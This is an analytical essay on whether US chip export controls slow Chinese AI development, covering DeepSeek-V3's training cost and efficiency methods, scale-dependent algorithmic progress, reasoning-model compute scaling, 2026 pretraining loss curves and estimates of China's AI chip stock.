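Cheaper chips widen access too. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computation per dollar about every two years. If better methods also halve the compute needed every eight months, the cost of a given model halves ten times in five years, making it about a thousand times cheaper. A 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast a fall of that size. After those five years, a country cut off from new chips would pay nearly six times as much as one with full access, but its cost would still have fallen about 180-fold, because better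 methods account for seven and a half of the ten halvings.

Pilz and colleagues describe conditions under which the leader's advantage shrinks. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer helps there and latecomers catch up. Returns also diminish before performance reaches a ceiling. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold gap in compute produces a 0.08 difference in loss at Chinchilla's scale, but only 0.05 once both developers have ten times the effective compute. In direct contests such as financial trading, however, a small advantage can be enough to win.

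The example also assumes that both developers have the same methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's four years later. Such secrecy slows followers down. Publishing a model's weights helps them catch up, because it gives the model's capabilities even to people who could never have paid for the training.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

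In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its V3 model. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests, though it trailed both on factual knowledge in English. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

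The $5.6 million figure covers a single training run, but people compared it with the billions that American companies spend. DeepSeek excluded the cost of earlier research and of trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, whose training is not in the total. If final runs make up a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, a $5.6 million run would imply about $56 million of compute in total. DeepSeek's stock of chips was probably far larger than the run required. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, discussed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025). He put their cost at around $1 billion. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, about 4 per cent of that number.

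Some people doubted even the narrow figure, but it fits the other published numbers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, within the usual range for large runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by a different method and concludes that V3 is still subject to the earlier scaling laws. As Amodei noted, outsiders can check the model's size from its weights but not the number of tokens it was trained on, so that input remains uncertain.

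The run used about a third more computation than Google's 2022 training run for PaLM. A few weeks later, BIS set its threshold for controlling model weights at 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the size of the run.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

Most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. V3's 671 billion parameters are divided among many small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks eight experts, which are used along with a part that every token uses, so only 5.5 per cent of the parameters are active. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token and took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. It has eleven times as many active parameters as V3 and took eleven times as many chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges its results comparable to V3's or worse.

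The design works only if tokens are spread fairly evenly over the experts. Otherwise, chips with less work have to wait for those that hold the busiest experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly relied on a small correction to each expert's selection score, which the training program lowered when the expert was overloaded and raised when it was underused.

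DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can ruin the precision of all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave small groups of numbers their own scales and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit versions' loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit versions' loss.

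The other obstacle was communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers, and without further work the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. Its engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets the chips exchange data for one portion of text while calculating for another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

Much of this last work dealt with a bottleneck that H100 users also faced, although it looks like a direct response to the cut in the H800's links. DeepSeek measured those links, which run within a server, at 160 GB per second. It measured the network between servers, which the 2022 rule did not affect, at only 50 GB per second.

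### Did the controls fail?

The dispute became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had made R1 by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to V3, which trained the model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had done much the same with o1 a few months earlier, and R1's results were similar to o1's. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent after the release.

In *Whack-a-Chip*, the Berkeley researchers Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had already argued that the controls were futile. They examined Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent had released in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained the model on H20 chips, which were legal to sell to China. The training code showed that, to get more performance from the chips, Tencent used a mixture of experts and 16-bit numbers, divided the model across many chips with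 Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, and let the chips read one another's memory directly. The H20's large memory also helped. The researchers concluded that better software can defeat any control based on a chip's speed.

Hunyuan-Large shows that the 2023 limits left Chinese developers able to train strong models. It is weaker evidence that the limits did Tencent little harm. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but Tencent would have needed nearly seven H20s to replace each H100 for training. The methods were also public, and several came from American companies, so a developer with H100s could use all of them and stay just as far ahead in compute.

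After R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce compute more efficiently.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, nine to twelve months before his essay. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a margin equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute. By his estimates, an ordinary Chinese model at the end of 2024 would have cost as little as an eighth as much as Sonnet, and V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted.

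The conclusion does not depend much on his guess of a fourfold rate. At that rate, a cost of $5.6 million puts V3 on the trend if Sonnet cost between $32 million and $45 million. At the 2.7-fold rate, the range is $23 million to $30 million. Both ranges amount to a few tens of millions. However, the argument relies on Sonnet's cost, which Anthropic has not published exactly, and on a competitor's opinion of V3's quality.

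His case rests mainly on the performance effect. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. A method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40 per cent model to $5 million, but a company with $100 million would still spend it all, on a better model that would solve about 66 per cent on the same curve. American laboratories would also adopt DeepSeek's methods, so he expected that having more chips would still be valuable.

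V3 also did not test the stricter 2023 rules, because the H800s had probably reached China before those rules banned them, and any H100s in DeepSeek's stock must have been smuggled. V3 does count against the original 2022 rule, because chips bought through a gap that BIS closed in October 2023 were still training a near-frontier model more than a year later. A control on new sales therefore takes years to have its full effect.

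Amodei also claimed that the controls were not meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. Two weeks earlier, however, BIS had written that even small numbers of chips were dangerous in the hands of foreign militaries. By that standard, DeepSeek's stock of chips was a failure of the controls, but it was only a partial failure by the standard of the scaling argument, which concerns the largest training runs. Amodei expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought a chip shortage would matter at that scale. Final training runs have stayed smaller than this suggests. Tens of thousands of H100s would have been enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If a laboratory needs millions of chips, it needs them for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users.

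It is harder to determine whether a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Amodei replied that DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major American laboratories and was not much more constrained than they were. Both can be true, since a company may have plenty of chips for its current model but be unable to buy enough for the next. Companies also benefit from efficiency when chips are not scarce. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save compute, most of them worth about 1.2-fold and a few as much as tenfold. Export controls may have pushed Chinese engineers toward particular problems, but nobody has shown that the controls made progress faster than it would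 have been with more chips.

Amodei attributed R1's quick arrival to how new reinforcement learning for reasoning was. He estimated that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that. He expected this to change as spending on the new stage grew. Epoch AI adds that a lag of a few months behind o1 is not very surprising if efficiency improves several times a year, especially if distillation helped.

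### Methods that work better at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that better methods bring the largest gains to those with the most compute. They were testing the assumption, used in the examples so far, that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor.

The researchers first changed one feature at a time in a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, and including the switch from the older LSTM network, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to a factor of about 76, far below 22,000.

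Then they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, and the missing gains began to appear. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. This happens whenever two methods have different exponents. If the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−*p*) with the old method and as *C*^(−*q*) with the new one, the saving is proportional to

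*C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

The saving is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and it grows with compute if *q* is larger. The other features tested barely changed the exponent.

Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of typical notable models in 2023, gave an estimated total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer contributed a 352-fold gain, and Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

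A developer with less compute therefore gains less from the same published paper. Epoch AI gives figures from an earlier version of the study, in which switching from an LSTM to a Transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At that rate, ten times the compute makes the saving 2.6 times larger. If two developers using LSTMs had a tenfold gap in compute and both switched, the gap would grow to 26-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match their performance. Their actual compute would still differ tenfold, but the same shortage would reduce performance more because Transformers improve faster with added compute.

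A shortage of compute could also hinder discovery. A method may look useless in a small trial but prove valuable in a large run, and a laboratory that lacks the compute for the large run will not find out. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress, which is the opposite of the claim that controls spur efficiency. This effect did not hold back V3, though, because its training run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was easily large enough to benefit from both of the big changes.

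The evidence comes from very small experiments. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figures extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, and a slightly different exponent would change them substantially. Better data may also have the opposite effect, since Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They think better model recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which again favours whoever has the chips.

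How much a developer loses also depends on how long it stays short of compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), which is about whether AI could accelerate its own development, Tom Davidson describes a hypothetical company whose compute grows from 10²⁵ FLOP one year to 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its new methods reduce the compute it needs about threefold at the new scale and 2.5-fold at the old one. With these numbers, a developer loses little by missing one year's growth in compute, but the losses compound if it cannot expand for many years.

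*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a developer below a certain amount of training compute gains nothing from better methods, however good they are. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about smaller developers. They catch up more slowly if leading companies keep their methods secret, but they continue to catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the field.

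## 2024–2026: what compute buys beyond one training run

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues imply an advantage for whoever can afford the largest training runs, provided that larger runs still produce better models. In late 2024 many people in the industry doubted that they did. Headlines declared scaling dead, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and companies reportedly no longer gained enough from adding pretraining compute. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, and its poor reception seemed to confirm the reports.

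This threatened the first premise of the case for chip controls. If extra compute had stopped improving models, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could catch up by reaching the level at which the rival's models had plateaued.

### The shortage of text

The usual explanation was that developers were running out of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute needs about three times as many tokens. Epoch AI had estimated earlier that year that the public stock of human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

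A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs about 18 trillion tokens, a sixteenth of that stock. So text had not run out, though much of the stock is poor, and developers who train small models for longer use it up faster. Better text can also partly replace more text. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, improvements in training text between 2019 and 2025 saved far more compute than improvements in the models did.

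Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining never stalled and only became boring while reinforcement learning drew the attention. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 partly support this. GPT-4.5, the larger model, had a pretraining loss of 0.876, against 0.904 for the older GPT-4o, so it predicted text better. OpenAI did not publish the compute used to train either model, so it is unclear whether the loss fell as much as a scaling law would predict. But by the time GPT-4.5 appeared, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

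### Reasoning models and the price of a higher score

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek's R1 soon roughly matched. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent.

OpenAI published two graphs with this result. One plotted o1's AIME score against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute spent on each question at inference. The compute axis was logarithmic in both, and the points lay close to a straight line:

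score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*

Here *C* is the compute and *b* the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out in *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such a graph means compute must grow exponentially for the score to rise steadily. For example, o1's score rose from 74 to 83 per cent when it made 64 attempts at every problem and gave its most common answer, which took 64 times the inference compute. Many readers had taken the graphs as good news because performance kept rising.

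In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared how quickly scores rise with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. Raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times the inference compute. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same rise would take some 10,000 times the compute. At these rates, a developer with a tenth of the compute scores about 30 points lower if the shortage is in inference and 15 points lower if it is in reinforcement learning. That looks much worse than the 5 per cent rise in loss from a tenfold shortage in pretraining, but the figures come from one model on one test, in the range where scores rise fastest.

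Developers at first did so little reinforcement learning that they could scale it up greatly with a comparatively small increase in total compute. Suppose it takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Multiplying it by a hundred only about doubles the compute for the two stages together, but multiplying it by a hundred again raises that total fiftyfold. OpenAI used about ten times as much training compute for o3, its next major reasoning model, as for o1. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 4 as having roughly as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. A company with few chips could therefore achieve the early gains, as DeepSeek showed with R1, but later gains take much more compute.

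The gains were still large. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table shows some of these scores next to pretraining loss, as listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
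| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so only losses from the same company are comparable. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

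The change also appears across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. The speed-up began roughly when reasoning models appeared. Its cause is hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes, developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Three of the four measures in that study sped up. The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which suggests that this training improved some abilities much more than others.

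Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against the worry that developers were buying progress with ever larger inference bills that they could not sustain. A reader proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

### Why the total stock of chips came to matter more

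Rules based on training compute assume that a model's abilities are largely fixed when training ends. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that this assumption weakens if the owner can get better results after training by using more compute on each question. BIS's short-lived rule of January 2025 counted reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but inference falls outside any limit on training. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argued similarly in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that governments had treated the scale of pretraining as a bottleneck where they could monitor developers and shut some out, and that companies were now finding ways around it. He recommended more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks.

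Chip controls make a model's downloaded or stolen weights less useful to a company that lacks the compute for long reasoning. But a developer short of chips can still concentrate the ones it has. With a tenth of its rival's chips, it can use as much compute as the rival on any single question, but only on a tenth as many questions. A shortage of inference compute therefore limits how widely a country can use its best AI more than it limits the best result the country can get.

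Running a model soon takes more compute than training it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Suppose ten million people each ask such a model ten questions a day, and it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each question. That takes 7.4 × 10²² FLOP a day, which adds up to the compute of V3's training run every 45 days. With 500-token answers and no reasoning, the service would take nearly two and a half years to use that much.

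Reinforcement learning also resembles inference in the hardware it needs. The model produces many attempts, which is ordinary text generation, and the training program then rewards the good ones. Chips that generate separate attempts don't have to combine their results at every step, so a developer can spread them over several data centres. Fast memory, which the H20 has, matters a lot for this work, so the chip was much better suited to it than to pretraining.

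These uses make a country's total number of chips more important relative to the size of its largest training run. Developers can use the same chips to pretrain a model, generate attempts at problems, run experiments and serve users, and a country with few chips must choose among these uses. The national quotas in the rescinded Framework would have suited this situation better than its training threshold because they capped the total number of chips.

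### The loss curves of 2026

Pretraining came back into the discussion on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He reported the loss of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning) on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. He wanted laboratories to use this measure for shared safety limits.

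GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then changed little for almost three years, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

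Pachocki said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Two days later METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an analysis of the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Radar Digital. Capability indexes did not speed up as much.

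According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas capability tests often let it reason at length, so an improvement in loss need not produce an equal improvement in test results. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than its usual reports.

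Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces 10 per cent fewer tokens from the same text, each token carries more information, so an equally good model will show a loss about 11 per cent higher. Such a change could have hidden real progress in 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again. The choice of test text also matters, because a model trained on a larger share of code should do better on code without necessarily improving elsewhere.

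Anthropic's figures offer a separate check because they come from another laboratory and a different test text. According to 机器之心, its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss fell by 0.034 in the first 23 months and by 0.054 in the next 21, which is about 1.7 times as fast. This supports the view that pretraining sped up, but it also suggests that much of OpenAI's sevenfold jump reflects its slow earlier progress.

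In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives an ordinary explanation for such a jump and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. When its engineers solved the problem in early 2026, they could apply two years of improvements and a backlog of compute almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of about March 2026 in similar terms. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another large run, since such runs usually take three or four months.

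A rough calculation agrees with this account. Suppose OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown 2.6-fold a year after GPT-4, and loss had followed the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. After the three years and eight months to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss would be

0.91 × 2.6^(−0.050 × 3.67) ≈ 0.76

which is what OpenAI reports. The rate of 2.6 is an assumption that happens to give the reported loss, and it is well below the four- to fivefold a year at which the largest training runs have grown, by Epoch AI's estimate. The exponent comes from web pages, not code, and the calculation leaves out better methods, which should have lowered the loss further. Still, it suggests that the whole fall since GPT-4 did not require unusually fast growth in compute. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, and only that version would test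 the scaling law itself.

### How better methods can dominate while compute stays scarce

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding that amount in one run. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

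The statements are consistent because finding better algorithms requires training models to test ideas. The 29,000 H100s that could complete one run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days could instead test a thousand ideas with runs of 10²³ FLOP each. If one idea in a hundred works, the laboratory finds ten improvements. If each cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2, the size that Amodei gave for most such savings, together they make training about six times as efficient (1.2¹⁰). A laboratory with a tenth of the chips would find only one improvement, making its training 1.2 times as efficient. An outsider who compared only the two laboratories' final runs would attribute the difference in efficiency to algorithms, although the larger laboratory found more improvements because it had more chips.

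The example overstates the larger laboratory's advantage, because good researchers waste fewer trials, the easiest improvements come first, and the smaller laboratory may learn of the other nine from papers or departing staff. Still, it shows why a low figure for the final run is weak evidence that chips no longer matter.

Spending estimates support the same reading. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $2 billion on inference. If final training runs took a tenth of the $5 billion, as Denain and Wu estimated, they accounted for about 7 per cent of the total. These estimates rely on press reports and measure dollars, not computing operations.

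Better figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories disclose how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how auditors could check such disclosures using logs of every job a company runs. In its hypothetical example, a company under no limits uses 66 per cent of its compute to make models more capable. Under an agreed slowdown, that share falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

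Kaplan also expects that if governments or companies limited only pretraining, developers would turn to smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. A developer that cannot buy chips has less room to make this switch, because both stages use the same chips. This is a reason to control hardware rather than training runs.

### When AI systems do the research

Dario Amodei makes the newest version of the argument in his essays of September and November 2026. If AI systems carry out the research that improves AI, the number of chips limits how many systems can work at once and how many experiments they can run. A lead in compute would then produce a lead in methods, and that lead would matter most while AI is taking over research.

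The effect could build up over time. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year without help from AI, and a laboratory with enough chips to run AI systems that do research makes two years' progress in one. A rival with a tenth of the chips gets no speed-up. After a year, the leader's methods are nine times as efficient as at the start and the rival's are three times as efficient, so a tenfold gap in compute has become a thirtyfold gap in effective compute. After two years, the gap is ninetyfold. It stays at tenfold if the rival obtains the leader's methods as quickly as the leader finds them, so the argument depends on secrecy as well as chips.

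AI already does part of this work. According to 虎嗅's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI also reports that its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as early as 2027. The article also cites METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were growing at 1.9 times the historical trend, though METR left open other explanations for the growth.

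Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, mainly because it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

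A chip lead would also give a country's AI companies more time to work on safety. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. A company with a one-year lead would still be well ahead after such a delay, but a one-month lead would be gone. The delay helps only if companies spend the time on safety, and a government can't guarantee that they will by withholding chips from a rival.

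Two technical questions affect how strongly the argument favours chip controls. The first is how far the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found would tie AI researchers to large, expensive trials. Davidson accepts that this would slow self-reinforcing improvements in AI software, but guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and so already count only gains that appear at nearly their current scale. The second is how many chips a laboratory needs before these improvements become self-reinforcing. If software improvements alone can sustain the process, controls on new sales would come too late to stop a rival that already owns enough chips, though it would still progress more slowly than a laboratory with more.

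Others see no sign yet that AI's help with research has changed the pace of progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of notes begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in late 2026 that each leading laboratory had sped up only once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI sped up in 2024, with its first reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic sped up in late 2025, and the pattern looks much the same, with the rate of progress doubling suddenly and holding steady before and after. The simplest explanation would then be that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning about a year later than OpenAI. Together with gw's account of the loss curves, this makes the progress of 2026 look like the result of known methods, more chips and human effort.

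The data do not yet show which of these views is right, because a laboratory whose AI had begun to speed up its research would at first produce much the same curve. The answer matters more for the timing of controls than for the reasons to impose them. On either view, laboratories use compute to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and serve users. But withholding a chip in 2026 has more effect than withholding one a few years earlier or later only if AI is already speeding up its own development.

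## 2025–2026: how much compute the controls withheld

An export control can slow a laboratory only by leaving it with fewer chips, whatever it uses them for. The argument's third premise is that a government can deny a rival advanced chips, and its fourth is that older, domestic, smuggled or rented chips do not make up the loss. By 2026 analysts had counted enough chips to test both premises, though their totals are rough.

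### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 per cent, about 14 times as much. These figures exclude smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and counting those would change the size of the gap.

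ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from April 2026, counts every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. The total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world had about 20 million, of which the five American companies owned about 14 million, five times the Chinese total. They rent some of those to Chinese customers, so the two totals overlap.

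A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its known models, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech as another possible check. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China. But ChinaTalk was confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude.

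For pretraining, the largest single cluster matters more than total compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expected it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

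Chinese officials and experts often use a broader measure. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a Chinese academician's estimate that China has 21 per cent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. The estimate appears to cover all kinds of computing, so it is a poor measure of the effect of controls on AI chips.

| What is counted | American lead |
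|---|---|
| AI chips owned, without smuggled or rented ones | about 14 times |
| AI chips owned by five American companies, against all that Chinese companies can use | about 5 times |
| Colossus 2 against Huawei's Horinger site | about 14 times |
| All computing capacity | about 2 times |

### Chips bought before the rules closed

ChinaTalk divides China's compute into four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
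|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from American firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese designers, mainly Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Legal purchases are the best documented because the sellers publish accounts. In the two years before the October 2022 rule, Chinese companies bought roughly 198,000 A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100s. Over the following year, they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, equivalent to 155,000 H100s. The gap in the rule therefore let them buy two and a half times as much Nvidia compute in one year as they had in the previous two. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those A800s and H800s could together complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days.

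Chinese companies then bought about 1.5 million H20s. Together, these equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.8 million in memory speed, which often matters more for inference. Totals in H100-equivalents based on arithmetic speed can therefore understate the inference capacity the H20s add eightfold.

### Smuggled chips

CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median would account for about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total for 2024 and 2025 combined at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

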